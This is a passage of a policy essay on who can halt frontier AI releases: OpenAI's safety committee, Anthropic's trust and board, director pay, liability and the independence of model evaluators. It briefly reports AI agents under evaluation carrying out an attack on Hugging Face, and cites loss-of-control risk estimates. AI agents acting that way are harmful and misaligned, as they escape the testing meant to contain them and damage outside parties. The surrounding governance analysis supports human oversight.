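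The framework is out of date. It was written in April 2025, before the restructuring, and does not mention the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to severe risks in May, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that the company was rewriting it by August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, still gives the committee an oversight role. A candidate should ask to see the new draft, because it could change which decisions reach the committee. The committee's authority could change too. The memorandum requires the Foundation to notify California's attorney general before any material change to it, but not to get the attorney general's consent.

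Kolter has good formal access to information. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive. This access does not help if managers have not informed the directors either. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that the board would need information to oppose the chief executive but relied for it on groups whose members he controlled. The 2025 framework left the chief executive in charge of appointments to the advisory group.

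The people who test for severe risks also work for the company. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did this testing, in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, the committee depends on employees of the company whose releases it may have to stop.

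The attack on Hugging Face shows how much this could matter. *Not For Private Gain* reports that on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to the evaluation they were running, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee. Halting a release would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were still in testing. The committee also oversees development, so it could have demanded stricter safeguards, but only if it had known about the problem.

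Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors and would need help to check what engineers tell them. The memorandum obliges the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The committee may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed. An audit committee at a listed company is in a clearer position because federal law lets it hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense.

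Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. The second appears to be the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

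### Anthropic's trust, founders and board

At Anthropic, two groups outside the ordinary shareholders choose the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the seven, as Stokel-Walker reports. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders decide by majority vote how to use the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each continuing founder has one vote. Any four of the seven can therefore cast the whole 50.1%, but chief executive Dario Amodei cannot do so alone.

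The trust should have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five. In its 2023 account, Anthropic said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and that the company would have to notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. The account also describes a "failsafe" that lets large majorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. After reading the full 2026 prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A director the trust elected for their independence would therefore depend on a body that company insiders could weaken.

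The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive either. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. To replace the chief executive, the trustees would have to elect directors who agreed with them.

It is less clear who could stop a release. Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the trustees do not vote on releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board.

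The board probably has the power to stop a release. Delaware law puts a corporation's business under its board's direction unless the charter provides otherwise, so four of the seven directors could vote to hold back a model. But they can only vote on a release they know about. Unless managers are required to bring dangerous models to the board, they have a lot of control over which ones it considers.

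Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, both from outside the company, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the prospectus. The committee is not known to have its own staff or the authority to halt a release by itself. To get the full board to halt one, its two members would have to persuade two more directors. The motion would fail if one of the trust's four directors sided with the board's other three directors.

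The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, where she helps choose candidates for the board that is supposed to oversee her. The trust still decides who fills its own four seats.

### Meta and xAI

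A candidate for the board of Meta or xAI could more easily work out who holds power over the board. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta because his shares carry ten votes each, so he can elect or remove every director even if all the other shareholders disagree. Elon Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's public offering concentrated power with him. Neither company is known to have a body like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation that chooses directors independently of the person in charge. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half the votes between them at its parent, Alphabet.

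When the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, independent directors can still outvote him in a board meeting, but they know that he can replace them. He may well listen to a safety committee, and can protect it from investors who want faster releases, but the committee's influence then depends on his continuing to agree with it.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. The Straits Times notes that the company had spent years pushing back against shareholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. This shows how little outside shareholders can do when one person has most of the votes, though it does not show what Meta's directors said in private.

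### November 2023 at OpenAI

Directors can also be forced to reverse a decision that they had the formal power to make. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No shareholder had the votes to overrule the board. But TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by venture capitalists, by OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, and by Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

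Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. So the episode does not show what would happen if directors halted a dangerous model. Staff and investors would probably accept a delay of a few weeks more easily than the loss of their chief executive, and Kolter's committee has since obtained two delays without a fight. A long halt just before a public offering might provoke something closer to the 2023 revolt, because employees' shares would be at stake again.

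Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Although the board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, it could not stop a release it heard about afterwards.

People who know Anthropic's structure disagree about whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that it could not, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Anthropic's directors have duties to shareholders that OpenAI's non-profit board lacked, which might make them less likely to surprise investors. But their power would still depend on whether employees were willing to stay after the board exercised it.

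### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given outsiders a different kind of power through its Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The panel's members are not directors of Meta and do not owe its shareholders a director's duties. Two members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the panel has issued more than 200 decisions, and that Meta must obey its rulings on whether a post stays up. The panel has also made more than 300 recommendations and, by the panel's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part.

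Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that can make some binding decisions and publish their reasons. Companies should not be able to withdraw the bodies' funding. Members should serve fixed terms and lose their seats early only for good cause, and companies should have to reply publicly to the bodies' advice as well as their rulings.

Anthropic's trust falls well short of this. Yoshino and Lemos object to its one-year terms and to shareholders' power to override it, and they wrote in July 2026 that it operated in "near-total opacity". The prospectus has since made the trust's powers clearer. Yoshino and Lemos also cite another member of the panel, Suzanne Nossel, who has criticised Anthropic's "constitution", the principles it published for its Claude models, because nothing enforces it. OpenAI's committee does have binding power, but it does not publish reasoned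 decisions. Outsiders learned of its two formal delays because Kolter had to testify in court.

The Oversight Board's job is easier than a safety committee's in some ways. The board can take time over a single post and explain its reasoning openly, and a wrong decision usually does Meta very little harm. A safety committee might have to decide within days whether to hold back a product worth billions, using evidence that would help attackers if it became public.

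Meta also kept control of its wider policies. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and looser rules on hate speech. Three months later, the Oversight Board complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure. A safety committee with a veto over individual releases could find that the company had changed its risk thresholds without consulting it. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in defending their institution, but they admit that it is "far from perfect". The secure terms they demand would address a weakness at every developer discussed here.

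### What a director can do without a veto

Some people will think this view sets too high a standard for how much power a director should have. Most directors have never had a personal veto, but they can still question managers, record their dissent and resign publicly.

Directors probably achieve the most by asking questions. Kolter says his committee delayed models more often by asking for information than by formally requesting a delay. Managers who expect difficult questions also have a reason to test a model more thoroughly beforehand. Delaware law helps by letting directors inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. But managers take Kolter's questions seriously partly because his committee can halt a release if it dislikes the answers. At Meta or xAI, the controlling shareholder could answer every question and still release the model.

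A director who loses a vote on a release can ask for the minutes to record their objection and the reasons for it. This makes the other directors think about how they would later explain ignoring a written warning, and it helps the dissenter show that they did not ignore the risk. It does not stop the release, and the public will not normally see the minutes.

Resignation can make the disagreement public. When a director of a company with publicly traded shares resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, federal securities rules require the company to disclose the disagreement within four business days. The company must also file any letter the director has sent it about the resignation. These rules apply to Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI is not yet covered because its shares do not trade publicly. Even after a listing,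 the rules would not cover Kolter, because he is a director of the Foundation, not the company.

A director who threatens to resign may win a delay that argument could not, because a resignation letter can embarrass a company just when it needs the trust of customers and investors. But a director can resign only once. Afterwards they have no vote and no access to information, they must still keep the company's secrets, and whoever controls the seat can fill it with someone more agreeable.

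Resigning may not end a director's responsibility. In 2013 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a suit against the independent directors of Puda Coal, whose chairman had secretly transferred the company's main business to himself. Some of the directors had resigned after discovering the transfer, and the judge was troubled that they had left the company in the chairman's hands.

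## Pay that attracts people and pay that compromises them

Directors can more easily oppose a release, or resign over one, if they do not need the fee. If companies paid very little, directors would depend on the fee less, but mostly rich people and people already committed to AI safety would take the seats. A university scientist or a retired regulator might not be able to give up other paid work for a low-paid seat. Higher pay would attract more candidates, but they would be more reluctant to lose it. Directors paid in shares have a personal reason to hope that nobody finds a problem.

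### Directors' shares and trustees' cash

Anthropic had no formal pay policy for outside directors until September 2026. According to Financial Express's account of its prospectus, each is now due $100,000 a year in cash and a stock award worth $325,000, plus $30,000 in cash for chairing a committee. The policy began the day before the registration statement took effect, which Anthropic (2026) dates to 18 November, but the stock awards don't start until the 2027 annual meeting. A committee chair will then receive $455,000 a year. The reported fees include nothing extra for committee members who are not chairs, so at least one of the two members of the safety and risk committee may receive no extra pay for that work.

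Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust each receive $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil Shah, receives another $25,000. They may not buy or hold Anthropic shares, and their pay cannot depend on the company's profits or actions. An ordinary director will receive the same total as the trust's chair, $425,000 a year, but more than three-quarters of it will be in shares.

Shares give a director a reason to prevent accidents that would lead to lawsuits and lost customers, but no reason to prevent harm to strangers that never costs the company anything. They can also make a director want bad news to come later. Suppose a director has built up $1.3 million in shares over four years, and halting a dangerous model would cut the share price by 20%. Voting for the halt would cost the director $260,000, more than two and a half years of cash fees. The accident the halt might prevent is uncertain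 and may happen after the director has sold the shares.

The value of an award can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the director's work. A $325,000 award would be about 3,916 shares at the offering price of $83. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. The award would have been worth about $437,000 at the open and $381,000 at the close.

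A fast-growing company's shares can become worth far more than the fee a director agreed to. In June 2025 Anthropic gave its chief executive options to buy shares at $2.38 each, Financial Express reports. A $325,000 award of shares at that price would have been worth about $11.3 million at the public offering 17 months later. Someone who joined the board of a younger developer might see a similar gain. Anthropic's new directors should not expect one, because the offering valued the company at around $1.5 trillion and it can hardly grow 35-fold again.

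In 2021 and 2022, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, sold about $280 million of shares that she had received through her director's options. She later called the money life-changing. A Delaware judge cited this in 2024 when explaining why she doubted that the board had been independent of Elon Musk in approving his pay. The state's Supreme Court restored Musk's pay in 2025, but the judge's concern about Denholm would apply to anyone whose fortune came mainly from a board seat.

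The accounting researchers Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson found in 2008 that companies that gave audit committee members more stock options were more likely to have to correct their published accounts. This does not prove that the options made members less careful, since riskier companies may use more options, but it is a reason to be wary of paying a safety committee the same way.

The trustees' flat cash pay doesn't depend on the share price, but they still have $400,000 a year to lose. Their terms last only a year, and Anthropic says they choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", so a trustee who needed the money might avoid arguments. The trust itself also depends on the company, which paid it $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Five trustees' fees would account for only about $1.5 million of that, so the trust presumably has money for staff and advisers too.

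Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust partly because being a public benefit corporation does not align directors' incentives with the public's interests. Anthropic's registration statement describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", but the directors hold the power to stop a release, and they will receive most of their pay in shares. If Anthropic wanted the people who make that decision to be financially disinterested too, it could pay its safety committee entirely in cash.

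### Other directors and AI researchers

Anthropic's directors will earn somewhat more than those of most large companies. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart put the average pay of outside directors at S&P 500 companies at a little over $320,000 in 2024, more than half of it in shares. Paying directors partly in shares is normal, and investors usually like it because it gives directors a reason to care about the share price, but that same incentive is a problem for someone overseeing safety.

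OpenAI is private and does not have to publish a comparable pay policy. Before its 2025 restructuring, it said its independent directors held no equity. But even if the members of its Safety and Security Committee receive only cash, they serve the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. A halt that reduced the company's value would leave the foundation with less to give away. Its directors would not lose their own money, but they might still hesitate to damage the charity they run.

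A senior AI researcher could earn much more as an employee than on a board. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares held by staff with at least two years at the company, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anyone who reached that limit had at least $10 million in shares. That year Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff $100 million signing bonuses, though Meta's managers disputed how common such offers were.

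A board seat does not need to match these sums, because it is part-time. But a researcher employed by one developer could hardly oversee safety at a rival, so many of the people who best understand frontier models would have to leave a much better-paid job to join a board.

The people who joined Anthropic's board did not need the money. The Standard reports that the lead independent director is Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix, and that the safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan doesn't depend on his Anthropic fee, so he should find it easier to oppose the chief executive. But his job at Novartis is very demanding, and his experience is in testing drugs.

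### What $455,000 buys

One way to assess a committee chair's pay is to ask how large a yearly chance of losing all the personal wealth that a court could reach it would justify. The chair earns about $1,500 an hour. This comparison assumes that they work 300 hours a year and have $10 million within a court's reach.

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, breaks even when the expected loss equals the pay. For someone with $10,000,000 to lose and yearly pay of $455,000, that happens when the yearly chance of losing everything is about 4.6% ($455,000 ÷ $10,000,000).

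Few people would accept that gamble. Over ten years it would add up to more than a one in three chance of losing everything. For most people, losing their last million dollars would also hurt much more than gaining another million would help.

Economists often describe this kind of caution by assuming that doubling someone's wealth is worth the same to them whether they start with $1 million or $10 million. Suppose the chair also has a $1 million pension that no court can touch, so they start with $11 million in total. They keep the year's pay whatever happens. With amounts in millions of dollars, they break even when

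(1 − *p*) ln(11.455) + *p* ln(1.455) = ln(11).

This gives a *p* of about 2%, less than half the risk-neutral person's threshold.

The threshold falls further if the chair could have spent the time on other paid work. At $1,000 an hour, 300 hours are worth $300,000, which leaves only $155,000 to compensate for the risk. The risk-neutral person then breaks even at 1.55%, and the cautious one at about 0.6%. The shares add to the chair's risk, because an accident serious enough to ruin the chair would probably cut the share price too.

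The same pay also attracts richer candidates less. For someone with $100 million exposed, it covers the expected loss only if the chance of losing that money is under 0.5%, even if they are risk-neutral and place no value on their time. So low pay tends to exclude people who need an income, and fear of liability should most deter the wealthy people who can afford to serve.

These lower thresholds are still high compared with the record Black and colleagues compiled, in which outside directors very rarely paid anything themselves. Even WorldCom's directors gave up only about a fifth of their combined net worth, not counting their homes and pensions. If insurance works as it usually does, $455,000 is generous compensation for the financial risk. A candidate who declined would have to think that overseeing AI was far riskier for directors than overseeing an ordinary company, or have other reasons.

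### Costs that the fee does not cover

One such reason is having to sell shares. An Anthropic trustee has to give up any shares in the company, which costs most outsiders nothing but could be expensive for a former employee. Someone in California who sold $10 million of shares that had cost them almost nothing could owe more than $3.5 million in federal and state tax. They would probably owe much of this eventually, but they would have to pay it sooner and would miss any later rise in the share price. Federal officials can defer the federal tax when ethics rules require them to sell, but a private company's trustees cannot.

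Other work can be a bigger obstacle than pay. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation for two early departures from the trust. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Anthropic did not mention pay or liability in either case, and a larger fee would not have removed either conflict.

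Directors may also have to give up other work. US antitrust law generally bars a developer's director from sitting on a competitor's board. A lawyer might have to turn away clients who are suing the developer or negotiating with it. Other researchers might no longer trust an academic director's work on the developer's models.

The time commitment is also hard to predict. A year with an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could easily double the 300 hours, and the chair's pay would then fall to about $760 an hour. Narasimhan would struggle to find another 300 hours while running Novartis.

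### Who pays the evaluators

An outside evaluator faces the same dilemma and also has to pay its staff. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, so it investigated the Hugging Face attack without a fee from OpenAI. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* explains that it relies on a wide range of donors to keep its evaluations independent.

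METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project with RAND on detecting dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR's share. METR's other supporters include charitable foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office.

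This does not make METR completely independent of the industry. Developers give it free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens" and which would be expensive to replace. Its donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and that its reports on companies disclose any that remain.

METR also has to compete with developers for staff. Its founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research and might otherwise work at a frontier lab. Developers can offer such people shares that may become worth millions, while a non-profit can offer a good salary but no shares.

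Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly and that their industry should be modelled on larger, well-established ones. Apollo has a financial interest in this, but the developers can afford to pay. WGCU reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than a thousand times what Brundage and colleagues expect even the most demanding audit to cost in a year. There seems to be little reason for charities to pay to check a company of that size. They might also lose interest, whereas the Illinois law will require an audit every year.

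The case against charging is that a developer can stop hiring an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, or attach conditions to the money. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Its contract kept it from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the problems in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch later said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

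An evaluator funded by donations can also come to depend on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in 2026, including one grant of $22.7 million in October. Coefficient Giving does not sell AI models, so it has less reason than a developer to want a flattering result. But its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

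For-profit evaluators can raise money from investors, who may also own shares in the developers being evaluated. Irregular, a start-up that tests how well models can hack computer systems, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. An evaluator with this kind of funding can afford to turn down one client, but its investors expect growth, and it has only a few frontier developers to sell to.

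An evaluator's independence depends largely on whether anyone who would benefit from a favourable report can cut off its income. An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports this. A common fund that developers paid into but did not control might ease the problem. Governments could also pay evaluators directly, but in the United States the money would depend on an administration whose officials have distrusted many of the people who do this work.

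## Do qualified people in fact decline?

The best evidence that able people will serve is that several already do, even though they had plenty of other work to choose from.

### People who accepted

Ben Bernanke joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2026. He chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for research on banks and financial crises. Anthropic also wants his advice on its economic research, so part of the job suits him. But trustees elect directors and do not sit on the board, so his decision to join is weak evidence about whether a director's oversight duty deters people.

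Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan both accepted seats on Anthropic's board. Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors before working in the first Trump White House, and Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates his appointment to February 2026. Narasimhan, a doctor and the chief executive of Novartis, joined later that year. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines.

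Anthropic's prospectus named both men, as KSL reports, so they accepted the risk of Section 11 claims over its share offering. Someone worried mainly about being sued would probably have waited until after the offering to join the board.

OpenAI has recruited people who know the technology better. Zico Kolter, who joined its board in August 2024 and chairs the Safety and Security Committee, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, helped develop a standard method for training models on human feedback, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

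Christiano publicly explained why he joined OpenAI's board, which new directors rarely do in any detail. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably, and he asked readers not to take his decision as an endorsement of the company's safety practices.

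He did not discuss pay or insurance. A more dangerous technology makes the seat more worth taking for someone with his views, but the same danger might put off a candidate who thinks mainly about lawsuits. Few candidates are likely to share both his expertise and his sense of urgency, so a retired banker or regulator may decide differently.

But bankers have accepted seats too. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that David Vélez, founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, have joined OpenAI's boards. OpenAI and Anthropic have evidently attracted prominent people from business and government.

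Outsiders see only the candidates who said yes. If each person a company approaches has a probability *q* of accepting, the company has to approach 1/*q* people on average to fill a seat. That is about 1.1 people if *q* is 90% and five if *q* is 20%, but the public sees one appointment either way. If the company approaches people one at a time and each approach takes two months, the seat takes about two months to fill in the first case and ten in the second. Long vacancies may therefore be a sign of refusals.

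### Empty seats and departures

Matheny left Anthropic's five-seat trust in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024. Both seats stayed empty until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined.

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust and that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had finished their terms. That left three of the five seats filled, and Bernanke later took the fourth. By a rough count, seats were empty for 39 of the 125 seat-months between Matheny's departure and Cuéllar's arrival, or nearly a third.

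This is equally consistent with several people having turned the job down, with three busy trustees having been slow to look for colleagues, or with the trustees having rejected many candidates because of conflicts of interest. Anthropic has not published how many people the trustees approached.

Bahl and Robinson both said they were honoured or privileged to have served, and both praised the company's attention to safety. Neither complained about the role, but few people would in a company's own press release, so their statements do not rule out disagreements. Still, no other account suggests that either left over liability, the scope of the work or pay.

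The trust's appointees also did not become a majority of Anthropic's board until Narasimhan joined in 2026. The delay is poor evidence that candidates declined, because Anthropic gave the trust its powers in stages.

OpenAI's directors have left for a wider range of reasons. Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, stepped down in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left a few months later to run for president. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats in November 2023 after voting to dismiss Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that the first board after his return consisted of Adam D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Summers resigned two years later, after Congress released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

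Toner and McCauley's departures fit the view that directors lack real power. Hoffman's illustrates how hard it is to find people who know AI and have no stake in it. None of these directors cited fear of liability.

### Public refusals

There is no public report of anyone declining or leaving a frontier developer's board or safety committee because of liability, the scope of the work or pay. The nearest thing to a refusal came soon after Altman's return, when OpenAI's three directors were all white men. Several leading women in AI told *Wired* that they would not join OpenAI's board if asked, because they feared the company would use them as tokens (MacLellan, 2023, *Mozilla adds 4 new directors from diverse backgrounds to its nonprofit board*).

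OpenAI had not offered these women seats, so their answers were hypothetical. In March 2024 it did appoint three other women to its board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had been a president at Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. None of the three was an AI researcher, so the people who said they would refuse may have been the ones with the most relevant knowledge.

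In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that Apple would not take up a planned observer's seat on OpenAI's board, a more limited role than a director's. Microsoft had given up a similar seat shortly before. Competition authorities were examining large technology companies' links with AI developers at the time, which is a likely reason for Apple's decision, though Apple did not confirm it. An Apple executive would not have been an independent director anyway, because Apple was OpenAI's business partner.

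Advisory bodies offer clearer examples of qualified people declining. In March 2019 Google named eight people to an outside council on AI ethics. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at Carnegie Mellon, declined his seat within days and wrote that he did not think it was the right forum for him. Thousands of Google employees were protesting another member's views, and Google abandoned the council less than two weeks after announcing it.

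Three years later, nine members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned together. The board had voted against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive publicly proposed putting such drones in schools. The nine objected that the company had bypassed them.

The Axon case is the best documented example of experts leaving an AI oversight role, and they left because they lacked power. But they were advisers, without a director's legal duties, so liability could hardly have been their main reason. The case therefore doesn't show that power matters more than liability to candidates for a seat on a board of directors.

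Refusals of board seats are hard to find, partly because search firms usually ask people informally whether they might be interested before the company makes an offer. Anyone with doubts can say they are too busy, and the company never makes one. The candidate has no reason to embarrass a powerful company by talking about it, and the company does not want the next candidate to learn that others declined first. Securities rules require listed companies to report when directors leave, but not when candidates decline.

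Audit firms have similar reasons to keep quiet. Partners decide in confidential internal reviews whether to take a client, and a firm that declines one engagement may still want to sell the same company other services. Firms that speak publicly tend to be looking for work. Desai and the auditor who wrote for Federal News Network both criticized the White House Accord, but neither announced that their firm would refuse to work under it. The lack of public refusals is therefore only weak evidence that people are not refusing.

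### How few independent experts there are

A company might also struggle to fill a seat because hardly anyone is eligible for it. Anthropic's registration statement describes its trustees as people "with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees after Bernanke's appointment had worked mainly in global health, national security, law and economics. Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier models, so the trust has some knowledge of AI policy, but it has lacked a technical safety researcher since Christiano left in 2024.

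The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His description fits the trustees' careers. Anthropic could reply that the trust's main job is to choose directors, and that a former Fed chair may be better suited to this than a machine learning researcher. That argument would be weaker for the safety and risk committee, because neither Narasimhan nor Liddell has a background in AI safety.

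Narasimhan's experience is still useful. A drug company has to decide whether trial results justify seeking approval for a product that could kill people, and regulators examine the evidence. He probably knows how to question scientists who are too confident in their own results, but he would need a specialist to tell him whether a test for dangerous capabilities was badly designed.

Specialists often have ties to developers because many of them learned about frontier models there. Christiano used to work for the company he now oversees. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models and has had developers as customers. The founders of METR and AVERI came from OpenAI. These ties don't prove bias, and a former employee may know exactly which questions to ask. A strict rule against past employment or business links would exclude many of the best candidates.

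Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, including those at AI companies. The fractions below are invented to illustrate how small the eligible group could be. If half of the 600 work for developers, 300 remain. If one in ten of those has enough experience to sit on a board, 30 remain, and if half of those have no recent job, shares or important funding connected with a developer, 15 remain. Six companies with three committee members each would need 18 people, so three seats would stay empty even if every eligible person said yes.

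The shortage looks less severe if each committee needs only one specialist. US securities rules take this approach to audit committees, which must disclose whether they have at least one financial expert and, if not, explain why. Six safety committees with one technical expert each would need six of the 15 people in the example, and people like Narasimhan and Liddell could fill the other seats. But six of the 15 would still have to accept, and the firms that test models would want to hire some of the same people.

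Those firms are small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes developers' reliance on a handful of third-party groups, mostly non-profits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR and Apollo each had at most a few dozen staff in 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute was larger, with more than 100 technical staff, but as a government body it cannot simply take on every American company's audit.

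Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus. If each of the Accord's six signatories wanted a team the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, the teams would need 36 people in total, about as many as METR or Apollo employed a year earlier. An evaluator might turn down a developer only because it had no staff available.

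Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". More money would let evaluators hire more people, but in the short term they would have to recruit many of them from developers, universities or each other, because experienced researchers take years to train.

Large accounting firms have many more people, but few with this expertise. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. An accounting firm could put both on one team, but it would still have to find the technical evaluators.

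Moving an expert into one oversight role can also weaken another. When Christiano joined OpenAI's committee, he kept his post as an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation states that he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI there and all evaluations of models, so the center lost his help with evaluations, one of its main tasks. His appointment also drew criticism that AI companies are hiring senior officials to influence regulation, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

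### What happened when directors' liability changed

Researchers have not studied whether liability deters people from overseeing AI, but they have studied directors of other companies when the law changed.

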